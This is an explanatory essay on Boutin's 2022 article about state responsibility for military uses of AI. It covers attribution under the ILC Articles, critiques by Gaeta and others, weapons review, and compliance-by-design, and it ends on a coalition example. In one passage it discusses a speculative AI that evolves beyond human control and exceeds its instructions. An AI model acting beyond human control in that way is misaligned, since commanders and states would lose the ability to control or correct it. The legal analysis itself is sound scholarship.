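# Boutin on State Responsibility for Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence

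## What does Boutin's article argue, and what law does it rely on?

State responsibility is the part of international law that sets out when a state has committed a wrongful act and what it then owes. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, applies that law to armed forces that use AI. She asks when a state is responsible for violations of international law involving AI. Until then, lawyers had mostly asked whether any individual would be responsible, and many feared that sometimes nobody would be.

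Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, which introduces an article by the researcher Marta Bo, gives an example in which an army programs such a weapon to attack tanks and it hits a bus full of civilians. A court can convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians only if that person had the required state of mind, roughly intent or knowledge. The soldier who switched the weapon on and the commander who gave the order both wanted to destroy a tank, and the engineers may never have imagined the bus. A prosecutor may therefore have nobody to charge with that crime for the passengers' deaths.

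In 2021, Bo examined whether courts could accept a less guilty state of mind, such as *dolus eventualis*, which means roughly that the accused foresaw that civilians might die and accepted the risk. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she found that in most situations where humans and machines work together, no one would be criminally liable even under the lowered standard, because autonomy in targeting changes what the people involved can know. However, Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes the idea that mistakes in war will always leave accountability gaps, with or without AI.

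### The responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" is older than the debate about weapons. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. Both rules depend on control, which the manufacturer hands to the operator through a manual describing what the machine will do.

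A machine that learns breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules while in use. Matthias imagined a Mars vehicle that stores images of the terrain it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this data to steer. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator never told it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on data it gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, which Matthias called the responsibility gap. According to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate, Robert Sparrow applied the term to autonomous weapons in 2007.

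In his examples, Matthias considers whether operators, programmers and manufacturers are responsible, and clears them of responsibility. He also observes that when an accident is no one's fault, society tends to bear the cost collectively, through taxes and insurance. Boutin, by contrast, writes about the state, a collective body that can be legally responsible in its own right.

Lawyers had decent reasons to start with individuals. Punishing people for war crimes is central to enforcing the law of armed conflict, as the Graduate Institute in Geneva explains in a piece on lethal autonomous weapons, and only human beings can commit such crimes. The focus on weapons came partly from politics, because governments had been debating "killer robots" at UN meetings for years and a coalition of campaign groups was lobbying for a ban. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the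 Principle of Distinction*, likewise describes a discussion that revolved around autonomous weapons and the gap they would supposedly produce. That article appeared two weeks after Boutin's and also takes up state responsibility. Criminal lawyers are still working on individual responsibility. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, examine how AI tools blur the line between human and machine decisions, and they reject strict liability (liability without fault) as the best answer.

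### The article and its thesis

Bérénice Boutin is a researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague. Her article appeared online on 28 November 2022 and in print in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, volume 36 (2023), pages 133–150. Grants from the Gerda Henkel Foundation (2018–2019) and the Dutch Research Council (2020–2024) supported the research. The second grant funded *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, an Asser Institute project that Boutin led. DILEMA examined subtle ways AI can reduce human agency and how to secure compliance with the law through design, and the article addresses both throughout. The project has led to an open access book, Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh (2026), *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*.

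The article covers three situations:

- A state uses military AI in the field and a violation of international law results. Boutin argues that the violation is attributable to the state, though often through the people who chose to deploy the system and less through the person operating it.
- A state develops or buys military AI. Here she argues for what she calls compliance-by-design, a duty to build the state's legal obligations into the system from the start.
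- Another state or a private company develops or uses the AI. A state can then bear what she calls derived responsibility, for failing in its own duties concerning the conduct of others.

On the first situation, Boutin concludes that there is no responsibility gap "as far as state responsibility is concerned". This is the article's best-known claim, but it covers only state responsibility, so the gap Bo found in criminal law remains. If no soldier or commander had the required state of mind, their state's breach of the law does not make any of them a war criminal.

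Boutin argues that state and individual responsibility "operate concurrently and complementarily", so neither replaces the other. She cites one author who finds state responsibility an unsatisfactory way to deal with autonomous weapons and another who prefers it to individual liability, and she sides with neither. This part of her thesis is well supported, because the main legal text on state responsibility expressly leaves individual responsibility unaffected. For example, a court can convict a commander for an attack while the state owes compensation for the same attack.

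Although state responsibility is only a complement, Boutin focuses on it because states are the main structures within which people develop, regulate and deploy military AI. She adds that, under the law, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct as well as pay for it, and where necessary give assurances that it will not do the same again. A state can also become responsible before anyone has used the system.

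### The ILC Articles

Boutin relies on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of 59 articles usually called the ILC Articles or ARSIWA. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted them in August 2001 after decades of work, and the UN General Assembly took note of them in a resolution that December. Lawyers treat the articles as the standard statement of the rules, although they are not a treaty, and Boutin calls them authoritative.

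The Articles set out secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken an obligation and what follows. The obligations themselves, such as the ban on targeting civilians, come from treaties and custom rather than the Articles, and lawyers call them primary rules. Almost all of Boutin's argument depends on this distinction, because the secondary rules are general and apply to AI without any change, while the primary rules determine how much a state must do to comply.

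Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. In the case of the bus, a lawyer would first ask whether the conduct that led to the strike was attributable to the state, and then whether it breached an obligation binding on the state, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

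Fault is not one of the conditions. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that, unless the obligation itself requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". This is the main reason state responsibility looks promising for AI. The prosecutor in the bus case got stuck on what the soldier and the commander had in mind, but for many obligations a claim against the state doesn't require proof of anyone's mental state.

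A state can breach many international obligations without being at fault, but not all of them. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, while some other obligations require only reasonable care. Boutin describes state responsibility as "objective in nature", with a footnote for exceptions such as genocide. The International Law Commission is more cautious, setting no general rule on fault and leaving the standard to each obligation. Civilian deaths therefore do not by themselves prove a breach, and whether an honest targeting error is a breach depends on how one interprets the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets. Boutin accepts that a state causing damage without violating international law incurs no responsibility under these rules.

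Damage is not a general requirement either. The Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other state has to show a loss. Boutin needs this point for her argument about development and purchase, where nobody has yet been harmed.

Five of the other articles recur in her argument. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), an unofficial copy of the full text, gives their wording, which in plain terms comes to this:

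- **Article 4:** The conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank, and this covers soldiers, commanders and ministries.
- **Article 5:** The same goes for a person or body outside the state's organs that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, so long as it is acting in that capacity.
- **Article 7:** The conduct of such organs and bodies, when they act in their official capacity, still counts as the state's even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
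- **Article 8:** The conduct of private persons counts as the state's if they are in fact acting on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 16:** A state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful had it acted itself.

When a state commits a wrongful act, Articles 30 and 31 require it to cease the act if it is continuing, to offer assurances and guarantees of non-repetition if circumstances require them, and to make full reparation for the injury, whether material or moral. Forms of reparation include restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation, and satisfaction, which may be an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology.

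Restitution cannot help the passengers on the bus, so reparation for them would mean compensation and perhaps an apology. The duties to stop the wrongful act and not repeat it could matter more for everyone else. Convicting a soldier may leave the weapon in service with the same software, whereas a state that owes guarantees of non-repetition might have to retrain the system, restrict where its forces use it, or withdraw it. Boutin notes that these duties arise whether or not anybody brings a claim. It may still be hard to get a state to perform them.

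### Why military AI and not just autonomous weapons

Boutin uses "military AI" to mean any military use of AI, including weapons. She mentions navigation, analyzing satellite images, estimating the damage from an attack, detention decisions, and medical triage. Two of her American examples show why she thought the debate about killer robots was too narrow.

Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017, uses machine learning to do the dull, time-consuming work of reviewing drone footage and to turn the footage into information that commanders can act on. Maven does not fire weapons. Project Convergence also helps direct them. Drones send reconnaissance data to algorithms, which combine it with other information and update digital maps. The algorithms then identify and rank possible targets, match each threat to the best available weapon, and pass the targeting information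 to fire control systems. Boutin cites a report headlined "Target Gone in 20 Seconds" about an army test in 2020.

Decision-support systems recommend an action for a human to accept or reject, and because a human makes the decision, they fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. Boutin objects that lethal and non-lethal AI are hard to separate in practice. Data that an army collects for surveillance may later inform a decision to strike. Someone who studies only the weapon therefore misses most of the points where software affected the outcome.

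Sari (2026), writing in *Defence Studies*, points to Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and to Ukraine, where AI is now used for tasks ranging from intelligence analysis and electronic warfare to operational planning and target engagement. Scholarship has been slower to develop. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, found that decision-support systems had still received comparatively little attention, and they question the common view of these systems as harmless aids. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) examines AI that influences a state's decision whether to go to war.

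Boutin identifies several features of machine learning that create problems for the law. The systems are opaque, in that neither developers nor users can usually explain why a system produced a given result, so it is hard to establish afterwards why a strike went wrong. They can also act autonomously, outside direct human control and sometimes unpredictably, which weakens the link between what the operator did and what happened. Boutin also warns that these systems can rely on details no human would use. In one experiment, an algorithm meant to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow in the background.

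Speed and scale undermine the idea of human control more than any of these. A system may process more data in a split second than a person could ever read, and that person is then asked to approve its recommendation. People in this position often follow the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Boutin attributes this to operators having no real capacity to evaluate the recommendation, but that explanation doesn't separate operators who can't check it from those who can but defer anyway. More time and better information would help the first group, while the second needs training and a command culture in which people can say no. In either case, a court could learn little from the signature on the strike about who made the decision. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, raises a similar concern about current systems.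 It warns that judgment may become a matter of procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

The last feature is the importance of design choices. Programmers specify the system's goals, someone decides which data are representative enough to train it on, and the buyer's requirements determine how much an operator will see and how long they will have to object. People make these choices, often years before a strike. According to the Commission's commentary, every act of a state must involve an action or omission by one or more people. If the operator's click now contributes little to the decision, a lawyer who wants to hold the state responsible has to find that human conduct elsewhere.

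## When an AI system is used in an unlawful attack, whose conduct makes the state responsible?

Boutin and her critics agree that a state is responsible when its armed forces use today's AI in an unlawful attack, but disagree about why. Boutin thinks a lawyer has to find a person whose conduct helped bring about the violation. Paola Gaeta, a professor of international law in Geneva, thinks it is enough that the state's armed forces carried out the attack. The difference affects what a victim's lawyer would have to prove.

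### Human conduct and causation

Because a state can act only through people, Boutin concludes that it can be responsible for harm only if the harm originates in something a person did or failed to do. Her main critics accept this as a reading of current law.

Her other premise is more tentative. "It can be argued", she writes, that attribution also needs a causal link, meaning that the person's conduct caused or contributed to the breach. If a machine runs largely by itself and its operator cannot influence the outcome, the operator's conduct may not be a basis for attribution. Some authors find the matter simple, because whatever a soldier does on duty counts as the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin replies that the critical question is whether there is any human conduct to attribute.

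This reply conflates whether there was human conduct with whether the operator had control over it. An operator who presses "approve" acts, and one who lets a countdown run out fails to act, so there is human conduct either way. Pressing the button is also a cause in the ordinary sense, since the missile would not have flown without it. But the operator may have no real chance to decide otherwise. Boutin's underlying concern therefore seems to be control more than conduct or causation. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), an earlier paper for a Dutch advisory committee, she described the main issue as whether a state is responsible for an operator's conduct when the operator lacks sufficient control over it.

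### Boutin's four scenarios

Boutin sorts AI systems by how much control people have over them. Attribution is easiest when the operator has real control. Her example is object-recognition software that aids the operator's vision while the operator also looks at the scene directly. The operator's own acts contribute to the outcome, and Article 4 attributes those acts to the state.

Other systems run by themselves once somebody activates them. An air defence system in automatic mode identifies incoming threats and fires at them within limited parameters. Its operator may be able to abort an attack but has little time and a poor picture of the situation, so Boutin considers the override meaningless. She bases the state's responsibility on the conduct of those who decided to deploy the system and set limits on its attacks, who may be commanders or politicians.

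Armies may already have used weapons like this to attack as well as defend. Sari's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* discusses a press report from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers in mid-2024. If such a drone had killed a farmer, Boutin would look to the conduct of the people who ordered the test and decided where the drones could fly.

Boutin calls supervised systems, such as decision-support software that suggests targets, a grey area. The operator is formally in charge but may be unable to judge a recommendation properly. In that case, Boutin would base attribution on the conduct of those who adopted and deployed the system, because they were in a position to ask what it could do, where it failed and how much supervision it needed. How much control the operator had determines whether attribution rests on the operator's conduct or theirs.

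In Boutin's final, openly speculative scenario, people build AI systems that can evolve beyond human control and that they come to regard as independent, perhaps sentient. The link to any human conduct could then be "too vague and weak" for attribution. To address this, she considers treating the AI as an agent of the state, acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, as Article 8 requires. Article 7 could cover cases in which the AI exceeded its authority. But she warns against this approach because it implies that AI systems can and should count as independent agents, which supports the claim that they have moral agency or legal personality. She would rather lawyers preserved the role of humans.

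### An example: the house

Suppose a decision-support system proposes a house as a target, an operator approves within seconds, and the strike kills a family of civilians. Suppose also that the strike was unlawful, since whether a mistaken attack is a breach is a separate question. The time pressure is realistic, as Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, wrote in 2026 that reporting on AI-assisted strikes against Iran had raised concerns about legal review under severe time pressure.

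A lawyer following Boutin would first ask what the operator could have done. If the operator had live footage of the target, knew how old the intelligence was and was free to refuse, the relevant conduct is the operator's approval of the attack. But if the screen showed only an address, a score and a countdown, the lawyer would look up the chain of command for whoever brought the system into use or allowed only seconds per target. Boutin specifically says that deciding to deploy a system without verifying its reliability can contribute directly to violations.

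Gaeta's argument has fewer steps. The operator and the commander belong to the armed forces, and the armed forces attacked the house, so the attack is the state's act regardless of how much time the operator had.

Both routes lead to Article 4 and to the same state, and would do so even if many people had contributed to the deaths, as is likely. Bo expects failures involving autonomous weapons to be series of linked human and mechanical errors. Here an analyst may have entered an old address, the software may have ranked it too highly, and the operator may have approved it too fast. A criminal court would have to separate these people's contributions, but for state responsibility it hardly matters whose conduct one relies on, provided they all serve the same state. It would matter if an engineer at a private contractor made the decisive mistake, because such an engineer is not normally a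 state organ.

The two routes differ in what the family's relatives would have to prove. Under Gaeta's approach, they need to show that the state's forces carried out the strike. Under Boutin's, they may also need evidence about the operator's screen, workload and training, or about how the army came to adopt the system, and armies keep most of this secret. The relatives could argue in the alternative, since Boutin accepts the conduct of either the operator or the decision-makers. Even so, her approach leaves room for a dispute about control that Gaeta's avoids.

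Boutin's approach also has a technical problem under Article 2, which requires that the conduct attributable to the state be the same conduct that breaches the obligation. The ban on attacking civilians covers only attacks, and a ministry that adopts targeting software in peacetime hasn't attacked anyone. The further back Boutin goes to find human conduct, the harder it is to say that this conduct broke the ban. Adopting the software may have breached another duty, such as the duty to review new weapons, but that is a different claim from saying that the state unlawfully attacked the family in the house. Her approach works best for a commander who orders the use of the system in a particular operation.

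### Gaeta's objection

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, accepts that states act through people but denies that a person's conduct must have caused a breach for that breach to count as the state's.

Boutin begins with Article 4, under which an attack by soldiers is the state's act whatever weapon they use. An autonomous weapon, however advanced, is still only a tool. Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators think this covers even what soldiers do in a private capacity, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially.

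Gaeta then cites Roberto Ago, the special rapporteur whose reports were the basis for the attribution rules in the ILC Articles. Ago described attribution as a "normative" operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A state has no body, so only a legal rule can connect it to what a person does. The Commission accepted this view, explaining in its commentary that attribution depends on legal criteria "and not on the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". For Gaeta, attribution depends on whether the person was performing a function of the state.

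The Commission also kept attribution separate from breach, since an act can be attributable to a state without being unlawful. A causal test would blur this distinction because it would depend on whether a person caused an "event contrary to international law". Gaeta finds no mention in the Articles of any such event distinct from the wrongful act itself.

Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent. Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as sufficient for systems that are autonomous once activated, and for supervised systems whose operators have little control. But someone would also have to decide to deploy a fully independent AI, and Gaeta sees no reason why that decision should count for less. If deciding to deploy a weapon is enough for causation, then causation is present whenever armed forces use one, and requiring it rules out none of those cases.

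Gaeta argues that the fallback is also flawed, because Article 7, which deals with disobedience and excess of authority, applies only to those whose conduct is the state's under Articles 4 to 6, and not to agents under Article 8. This is a problem for Boutin, who is worried about AI that goes beyond its instructions. The Commission's commentary leaves some room, since the conduct of a group under a state's effective control may still be attributed to the state when the group ignores particular instructions. However, it is hard to see how an AI that has evolved beyond human control could be under anyone's effective control.

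The test is hard to meet even for human groups. In its 1986 judgment on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing, organizing and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, was not enough to make the state responsible for the force's conduct. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites this test as a reason to rely on Article 4 when a state's own military fields an autonomous system.

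Finally, Gaeta calls doubts about attribution "a dangerous intellectual exercise" because armies already disclose little about how they conduct attacks, and a state that used intelligent weapons could blame software that nobody can explain. But Boutin hardly gives states this excuse, since she finds a basis for attribution for every kind of system that exists today.

### How strong is the objection?

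Gaeta has the stronger argument about causation. Ago and the Commission are explicit on this point, whereas Boutin says only that her causal premise "can be argued" and cites no authority for it. She does not appear to have published a reply.

Recent writers have mostly reached Gaeta's conclusion. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (2026), attributes AI-aided hostilities by a state's armed forces to that state under Article 4 and applies no causal test. She finds attribution difficult only when a non-state armed group uses the AI, because attribution then requires that the state controlled the group. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) likewise treats an organ's conduct as the state's "irrespective of what executed the individual action", and argues that autonomy complicates individual responsibility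 instead.

Marques gives a central role to causation and to whether the state could reasonably have foreseen the harm. But he is mainly concerned with when a cyber operation counts as an unlawful use of force, which is a question about breach. On attribution, he follows the usual rule that the conduct of state organs counts as the state's own, so he gives Boutin little support.

Gaeta's criticism is less fair to Boutin's speculative scenario. Gaeta describes the problem as arising with any intelligent weapon that can operate without the operator being able to intervene. A drone that nobody can recall after launch would fit that description. Boutin would probably treat the drone as an ordinary system that is autonomous once activated, and hold the state responsible through whoever launched it. Her doubts concern only future entities that people regard as independent and that behave beyond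 human control. Readers who know her article only from Gaeta's summary would think she saw a problem with weapons that are already in use or soon will be.

The charge of inconsistency still holds after this correction, because somebody chooses to release even an AI that changes its own goals. One could reply for Boutin that such an AI might escape any limits, whereas people also set the limits within which an air defence system fires, but this seems to be a difference of degree. Boutin does not explain at what point the choice to release the AI would stop counting towards the state's responsibility.

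Causation matters again after attribution, because a state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused. Gaeta notes that a particular rule may also require a causal link to damage before there is a breach. In the example of the house, causation is easy to show if the wrongful act is the strike, because the strike killed the family. If the wrongful act is adopting a badly tested system, the state could reply that its forces would have bombed the house anyway based on other intelligence. This gives claimants a second reason to focus on the attack itself.

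### Could the AI itself be the state's agent?

In *Who Let the Bots Out*, a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog, Gupta (2024) also calls Boutin's reliance on causality a "fundamental error". He adds that she "absolves the state" of responsibility for fully autonomous systems. That isn't accurate, because she offers the Article 8 route for such systems, though she dislikes what it implies.

Gupta has more sympathy for the problem that led Gaeta to this view. The ILC Articles are written on the assumption that organs and agents are made up of human beings, so he rejects the suggestion that "organ" could already include an AI system. He relies instead on states' duty to prevent harm to people within their borders and to other states. A state that failed to restrain a rogue system would be responsible for that failure. Gupta admits that these are duties of due diligence, and a state could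 plead that it did its best or that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Victims would therefore be worse off than under Gaeta's approach, which attributes the attack itself to the state regardless of how carefully it tried to prevent harm.

Pacholska separates the existing law from what it might become. She imagines a military base guarded by an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an armed group approach at night, carrying machetes for protection. A fully autonomous version of the system fires on them without human confirmation of the target. In her view, the commander's decision to use that system was wrongful. The state is responsible because the commander is a state organ, and she requires no proof of a causal link.

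For future law, Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, akin to its organs, by reading Article 4 as if it referred to "organs or agents". She borrows a broad definition of "agent" from a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice. The definition covers any person through whom an organization acts, and she argues that it does not exclude objects. Because the weapon would come under Article 4, this version would avoid Gaeta's objection about Article 7. Pacholska insists that it would not give machines legal personality or moral agency, as Boutin fears it would. Gupta objects that the proposal has no basis in current law, which Pacholska herself acknowledges.

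The proposal is meant to be fair to commanders. A commander might deploy a weapon that had passed its legal review, in conditions just like those of the tests, and the weapon might still malfunction. Pacholska thinks it unfair for the commander to face disciplinary or criminal charges so that the state can be responsible. But state responsibility doesn't depend on charges against anyone. A blameless commander's act can still be the state's act, so the state can be responsible without anyone charging the commander or treating the weapon as an agent.

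Boutin's argument does not need the AI agent either. She writes that wrongful conduct involving AI can "always" be traced to human choices, yet in her speculative scenario the link to those choices may be too weak. The two statements are compatible if "always" refers to existing technology, or if a traceable link can still be too weak to count. On either reading, her conclusion that there is no responsibility gap holds for future AI only if one accepts the Article 8 route she advises against. If she dropped the causal premise, the decision to deploy such an AI would be enough to make the state responsible, and she could keep her conclusion and her insistence on the role of humans.

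## Can a state be responsible for developing or buying military AI, or for how others use it?

Boutin argues that a state can be responsible for buying unreliable targeting software in peacetime, before anyone comes to harm. The purchase does not break the ban on attacking civilians, but on Boutin's account it may break other rules.

Much of Boutin's argument is easy to accept. The ILC Articles do not generally require damage for a state to be responsible, and developing or buying a system is itself an act of the state. A defence ministry is a state organ, and Articles 5 and 8 cover many of the outside bodies that do research for it. If a private company builds the system by itself, only the purchase is the state's conduct. Doubts about operators who lack real control don't arise here, because officials wrote the requirements and signed the contract.

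Boutin still needs an obligation that applies this early. Many of the best-known rules of war are prohibitions, and a state breaks them only by doing what they forbid. She therefore relies on three positive obligations, which require a state to act.

### Duties that apply before anyone uses the system

Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, obliges states to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. A state must, for example, train its soldiers in the law and take appropriate measures to prevent violations. Boutin argues that this duty also requires states to design and train algorithms in line with humanitarian law, and not to develop or adopt technology that cannot comply with it.

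Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol (1977) places a more specific duty on states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this as one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

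Boutin's third source is human rights law, which requires states to take steps to secure the rights of people within their jurisdiction. It is useful to her because it also covers technology not originally developed for military use.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, agree with Boutin that the duty to ensure respect applies even before a war and covers developing, buying and selling AI, but they think a state breaches it only once harm occurs. They compare it with the duty to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a state breaches that duty only if genocide takes place. They also cite Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens. If they are right, a defective system that has never been used does not put any state in breach of Common Article 1.

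Boutin does not discuss Article 14. One could reply for her that an army that never teaches its soldiers the law has already failed in its duty, whether or not they commit a massacre. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, likewise treat failure to perform such a preventive duty as a breach in itself. However, the Conventions contain separate articles on teaching the law and none on algorithms. Boutin derives the duty to design software well from the general duty to prevent violations, and Coco and Dias's objection applies to that general duty.

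Article 36 avoids this problem because it requires the state to reach a legal conclusion. A state that adopts a new weapon without reaching one is in breach at once, even if the weapon turns out to be harmless. This makes weapons review the firmest basis for Boutin's claim that a state can be responsible before any harm occurs. Human rights law lies somewhere in between. Coco and Dias argue that a foreseeable risk is enough to trigger a state's protective duties, and that a state can't excuse inaction by pleading that AI is unpredictable, since states already know it is.

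### Whom Article 36 binds and what it covers

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, according to an article in the legal periodical *JUSTICE*, although the United States reviews its weapons anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 also binds such states as customary law. Bo and colleagues say it does not, unlike the other preventive duties they list, which bind every state. Coco and Dias report that many lawyers think it does. Human rights law may also provide a basis for requiring reviews. The *JUSTICE* article adds that the UN Human Rights Committee has linked legal review of new weapons to the right to life, and the United States and Israel are both parties to the human rights covenant that the committee monitors. But the committee's interpretations are not binding, so this is a weaker basis than a treaty article about weapons.

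Whether Article 36 covers decision-support software depends on the phrase "means or method of warfare". Boutin thinks the phrase arguably includes AI that is not itself a weapon. This is plausible for software that proposes targets, because it forms part of how an army conducts attacks, but much less so for software that schedules truck repairs. Most of the hard cases will lie between these, such as a surveillance tool whose output is later added to a target file. The question was still open in 2025, when Vestner and Borgesano's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looked to reviews of cyber weapons for criteria to decide which AI tools need scrutiny.

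It is unclear when a review of a system that learns goes out of date. Bo and colleagues found some agreement that a state should repeat the review after a change that affects how the law applies to the weapon, but no agreement on how to recognize such a change. According to Coco and Dias, a state must also do its own review when it acquires a system that is new to its forces, even if another army already uses it.

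Each state reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea did not attract wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. There are also few if any agreed standards for these reviews. Bo and colleagues, for instance, conclude that one can't say in the abstract whether a weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate. It is easy to show that a state held no review, but much harder to show that its review was inadequate.

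### Compliance-by-design

Boutin infers from these duties that states must practise compliance-by-design throughout development, training and testing. She borrows the idea from engineers and ethicists who try to build moral values into technology, and applies it to binding law. She expects this to involve risk assessments, testing, audits, certification and continued monitoring once a system is in service.

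In the example of the house, this might have led the ministry to require a screen showing the operator how old each piece of intelligence was. The ministry might also have tested how the software ranked outdated addresses, and whether operators caught mistakes in the time they would actually have. If operators did not catch them, the ministry would have had to change the system or the procedure before using it.

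The same duty applies when the state buys a finished product. Boutin argues that the buyer must both seek information from the supplier and test the system itself, even if the seller treats its training data as a trade secret or the model is too complicated for the ministry's staff to understand. "Wilful blindness is not an excuse for non-compliance", she writes. It seems to follow that a ministry should not buy a system if it can't get the information it needs from either the seller or its own tests, since otherwise a state could avoid its obligations by buying from secretive companies.

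However, none of the three sources expressly requires a state to build legal norms into a machine. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a system is lawful, and it may be lawful if soldiers use it only in certain places or against certain targets. The state can then comply by restricting the system's use, without changing its code. Common Article 1 lets states choose their measures, and design is only one option.

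Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, found that several of the principles governments have adopted for military AI go further than existing law. For example, humanitarian law does not expressly require weapons to be reliable or soldiers to understand the technical details of what they use. But Liivoja doubts that an operator could take the precautions the law requires with a system whose effects nobody can anticipate. The law therefore indirectly requires some reliability, because people cannot comply without it.

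Another objection is that humanitarian law is addressed to people. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* points out that the law's rules primarily address states, but that some imply a human responsible for ensuring that weapons comply. CORDIS's *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, a summary of an EU-funded research project, similarly concludes that the legality of an attack depends on the commander's intent, not the system's output. Under the project's test, a mistaken attack is not wrongful if the state can show that a reasonable commander with the information available would have chosen the same target. But design matters even under this test, because the software supplies much of that information, and a commander who sees only a score may reasonably act on it and still kill civilians.

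The law therefore supports a weaker version of compliance-by-design than the name suggests. A state must make sure that its software, people and procedures together allow its forces to obey the law. It may do this by writing a rule into the code, which will sometimes be the only way, for instance when a weapon operates out of contact with its operator. In other cases, more time or better training will be enough.

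Boutin comes close to this position herself when she considers whether the law can be turned into code. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A bridge's military value depends on the commander's plan and may change within hours, and there is no formula for how many deaths would be excessive. Distinguishing civilians from fighters can also depend on context that a sensor doesn't capture. Boutin grants that these principles "may not be reducible to code". She argues that if a system cannot comply with them, the state must either stop developing it or redesign it with enough human involvement, and that doing neither would be a failure of diligence.

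This is a good reply, but it means that compliance will often depend on the human, and an operator with ten seconds per target could not comply.

### Do states accept duties across a system's life?

States accept the general idea more readily than the details. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons affirmed in 2023 that states must comply with humanitarian law throughout the life cycle of such weapons and must not deploy a system that cannot comply. Boutin would go further, because she thinks the duty to stop can arise during development.

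The group's later drafts are less helpful to her argument. One of them, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contains measures for states to take before deployment and throughout the life cycle, but introduces them as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. This wording suggests that many of the drafters regarded the measures as good practice rather than existing legal requirements. In *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked delegates in March 2026 to delete the phrase because it wanted the measures in a binding treaty.

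The experts adopted their final report by consensus in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye then stated that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, according to another United Nations transcript. Other states may not share that view, but the consensus is easier to explain if governments could agree to the report without accepting any new duty. In November 2026 they agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status, Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

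Outside Geneva, about 60 states have endorsed a declaration on military AI that the United States sponsored in 2023, and a similar number have supported declarations from summits led by the Netherlands and South Korea. Liivoja observes that many such principles address human involvement throughout a system's life. The declarations are not legally binding. Boutin can cite them as evidence of what a careful state does, which matters for a duty of diligence, but not as proof that every design requirement is already law.

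### When an ally pulls the trigger

Boutin's derived responsibility comes in when somebody else uses the system, and the state answers only for its own failures.

In her main example, one state in a military coalition (the supplier) gives another (the striker) a list of possible targets that still need checking. The striker attacks straight from the list, without adequate human approval, and kills civilians. The strike is the striker's act, but the supplier may be responsible for helping under Article 16, since both states have a duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. The supplier is responsible only if it knew the circumstances.

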